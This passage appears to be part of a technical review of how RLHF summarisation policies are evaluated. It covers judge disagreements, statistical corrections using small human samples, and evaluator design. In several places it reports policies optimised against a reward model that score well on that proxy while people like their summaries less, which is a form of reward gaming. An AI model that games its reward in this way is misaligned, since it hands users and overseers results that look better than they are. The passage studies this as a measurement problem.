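There is little sign that this happened on a large scale. In direct comparisons of the policies on those 500 posts, the new method beat plain PPO or ReMax even more often with GPT-4 as the judge than with DeBERTa. GPT-4 was not used to choose the training cases, so its judgements are better evidence than DeBERTa's, though people did not judge the final summaries.

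*RED* reports a larger conflict. Li and colleagues trained TL;DR policies from LLaMA-7B and used a reward model and GPT-4 to compare them with the starting policy.

| Policy | Win rate by reward model | GPT-4: win | GPT-4: tie | GPT-4: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.1% | 56.5% | 2.0% | 41.5% |
| DPO | 53.8% | 64.5% | 2.5% | 33.5% |

PPO leads DPO by 23 points under the reward model but trails it by eight points under GPT-4. GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that it judged 200 posts. If so, the eight-point gap would have a standard error of nearly five points, so it isn't strong evidence that DPO is better. But sampling error on 200 posts can't explain the 31-point disagreement between the evaluators.

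A simple explanation for the conflict is that PPO appears to have optimised this same reward model, while DPO never used it. PPO should therefore score well on it whether or not its summaries are better. The conflict doesn't recur with LLaMA3-8B, where both evaluators put PPO well ahead of DPO.

Li and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose the best of three summaries for each of ten posts. They chose PPO's summaries 36.5% of the time, those from the paper's own variant of PPO 46.5% and those from the starting policy 10.0%. This matches both evaluators' ranking of PPO above the starting policy. DPO wasn't among the choices, so the test can't show which evaluator was right about it.

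### How can a few human judgements correct an evaluator?

People can settle such conflicts, but they don't have to judge every summary. Suppose an evaluator compares a policy's summaries with the reference summaries on 2,000 posts and reports a win rate of 72%. People then judge a random 200 of those pairs. On these 200, the evaluator reports 71% and people prefer the policy's summary on 63%. The evaluator seems to be eight points too generous, so we subtract eight from its overall figure:

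$$72\% + (63\% - 71\%) = 64\%$$

If the 200 posts are a random sample, this corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the evaluator is, but it can still be imprecise. Suppose the evaluator and the human label disagree on 30% of the sample, or 60 pairs. The counts must then be as follows.

| | People prefer the policy | People prefer the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator prefers the policy | 104 | 38 |
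| Evaluator prefers the reference | 22 | 36 |

People prefer the policy's summary in 104 of the 142 pairs (73%) where the evaluator scores it higher, and in 22 of the 58 pairs (38%) where the evaluator scores the reference higher. Each additional win for the policy under the evaluator therefore predicts only 0.35 more wins under human judgement.

The evaluator's win rate was one point lower on the sample than on all 2,000 posts, which suggests that the sample was slightly unfavourable to the policy. The simple correction adds the whole point to the human win rate, giving 64%. But the counts suggest adding only 0.35 of a point, and adding more makes the estimate noisier because it brings in the evaluator's noise.

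We can write both versions as one formula with a weight $w$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{200} + w\,(\bar e_{2000} - \bar e_{200})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the human win rate and $\bar e$ the evaluator's, with subscripts for the number of posts. A weight of 0 ignores the evaluator and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. For $n$ human labels and $N$ posts in total, the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\Big(w^2\operatorname{Var}(e) - 2w\operatorname{Cov}(h,e)\Big)$$

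where $h$ and $e$ are 1 if people or the evaluator prefer the policy's summary and 0 otherwise. The best weight is $\operatorname{Cov}(h,e)/\operatorname{Var}(e)$, which is the 0.35 above.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone, 2,000 posts | 72% | 1.0 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone, 200 posts | 63% | 3.4 points |
| Simple correction, $w = 1$ | 64% | 3.8 points |
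| Best weighting, $w = 0.35$ | 63.4% | 3.2 points |

Using the evaluator alone gives the smallest standard error but probably the least accurate estimate. The simple correction gives a noisier estimate than using the human labels alone. The best weighting helps only as much as adding 22 human labels, an increase of 11%. Scoring many more posts with the evaluator would barely improve on this, because the weak correlation between the evaluator and the labels limits the gain.

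With these win rates, the simple correction beats using human labels alone only if the evaluator disagrees with a single labeller on less than about 24% of pairs. Gold models for TL;DR disagree with a single labeller on 24% to 28% of validation pairs, so they are near or above that threshold. Even a perfect evaluator, which would match about 83% of single labels by the simplest estimate, would reduce the number of labels needed by at most about 40%.

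Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang found similarly small savings in 2018. They used the weighted version, which statisticians call a control variate, to combine automatic metrics with human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. This cut the cost of evaluation by 7% to 13%. They proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same metrics and human judgements. Larger savings would require less noisy human judgements or metrics that correlate better with them.

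Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the simple correction with a weight of 1. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages and other quantities, such as regression coefficients. Its basic form can do worse than human labels alone if the predictions are poor, as in the example. A later version, PPI++, estimates the weight from the data, so for a win rate it is essentially the same as the control variate. For a TL;DR experiment, choosing between prediction-powered inference and the control variate matters less than setting the weight sensibly and having an evaluator that closely tracks human judgments.

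Companies that compare language models using their users' ratings face a related problem. Users choose which model to use, so ratings of different models come from different kinds of people. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine a large log of such ratings with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and rerun the models to see what each would have written. They prove that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the reruns are enough to identify how good each model is, and the log can at most make the estimate more precise. The bias they study comes from users' choices and not from an evaluator's errors, but a learned evaluator can be treated like their log and the human sample like their experiment. The human sample makes the estimate valid, and the evaluator can at most make it more precise. In their tests, which included summarisation, none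 of six ways of using the log was best in every setting.

### Which summaries should people judge?

The correction works only if the evaluator's average error is the same on the labelled pairs as on the rest. Labels from the 2020 dataset don't guarantee this, because those summaries came from other policies. New labels on the starting policy's output don't guarantee it either, because optimisation can push a policy towards summaries that the evaluator overrates.

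The table gives an invented example with three saved versions of one policy. The fourth column shows each evaluator score minus the two-point bias found at the lowest KL divergence.

| KL divergence | Evaluator's win rate | Human win rate | Evaluator corrected with labels from KL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| 14 | 72% | 64% | 70% |
| 40 | 78% | 55% | 76% |

With labels from the first version only, the corrected score keeps rising and the researcher would choose the last version, which people like least. Labels at all three levels of divergence reveal where human preference peaks. They can also show whether the evaluator's bias grows steadily or jumps, which labels at two levels can't. Labels at one high divergence would correct the score there but not show where the decline began.

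With 200 labels for each version, the drop from 64% to 55% would be only about 1.8 standard errors. A sample this small is enough to detect a collapse but not to locate the peak precisely. It usually helps to have people judge the same posts at each level, because differences in difficulty between posts then partly cancel out.

Accuracy on old comparison pairs is a poor substitute for testing a reward model on the current policy's output. Pace and colleagues improved a TL;DR reward model by sampling 64 summaries from the policy, adding the best and worst as a new training pair, and repeating the process with newly trained policies. The repeated rounds reduced the gains in accuracy on held-out human comparisons but, according to their evaluators, made the reward model better at picking good summaries from the policy's own output. The summaries in the human dataset were orders of magnitude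 less likely under the policy than its own, so the old pairs tested the reward model on text it would rarely have to score.

The labelled posts should be a random sample of those the policy has to summarise. Choosing only pairs on which two evaluators disagree would be a good way to learn why they disagree, but it would miss every error they share. Researchers who oversample such pairs have to weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

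The labels used to choose a version shouldn't also be used to estimate its final win rate. Suppose four saved versions are equally good and people judge 200 summaries from each. If each win rate has a standard error of 3.4 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Lee and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing a saved policy with a language model judge and by inspecting about a dozen examples, then having people evaluate only that policy.

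### How should researchers design the evaluation?

An evaluator should differ from the proxy in both its labels and its pretraining. Pace and colleagues object to scoring a policy with the reward model it has optimised, and they trained a separate evaluator on different pairs from the proxy's, using the human comparisons held out for testing. But the evaluator was a smaller T5 model and the proxies were also T5 models, so their pretraining was related. They therefore used GPT-4 as a second evaluator and took their synthetic labels from PaLM 2, so that no policy would be trained on labels from the model that later scored it.

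GPT-4 rated the policies trained on PaLM 2's labels highly, which Pace and colleagues suggest could be a bias towards that method. They also cite Lee and colleagues' finding that people liked such policies as much as ones trained on human labels. Prompted judges from different companies may still favour similar summaries, so only human judgements of those policies could show whether GPT-4's ratings reflect bias or quality.

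Using more than one evaluator helps most when their errors are unrelated, as with the reward models in an ensemble. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives a formula for a simple case with two possible answers. Under this formula, two uncorrelated evaluators that are each right 75% of the time are right 83% of the time together. If the evaluators' scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would be right no more than 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues also use a small set of examples with known answers to choose how much weight each model gets, though they tested this on visual questions and mathematics rather than summaries.

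For summaries, reporting each evaluator's result separately is better than publishing only an average, which would have hidden the conflict between DeBERTa and GPT-4. When evaluators agree, as they did on the new method in that experiment, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one the researcher chose. People can directly compare summaries from two policies that the evaluators disagree about. About 600 comparisons would give a standard error of two percentage points, small enough to detect a preference of 54% to 46%.

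Even human win rates can change a great deal when adjusted for summary length. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the policy trained on PaLM 2's labels to the starting policy 71% of the time, but its summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting policy. A regression on relative length estimated that the win rate would be 59% if the summaries were equally long. Such an adjustment can also remove credit for real improvements, so a report should give the raw win rate, the adjusted one and both average lengths.
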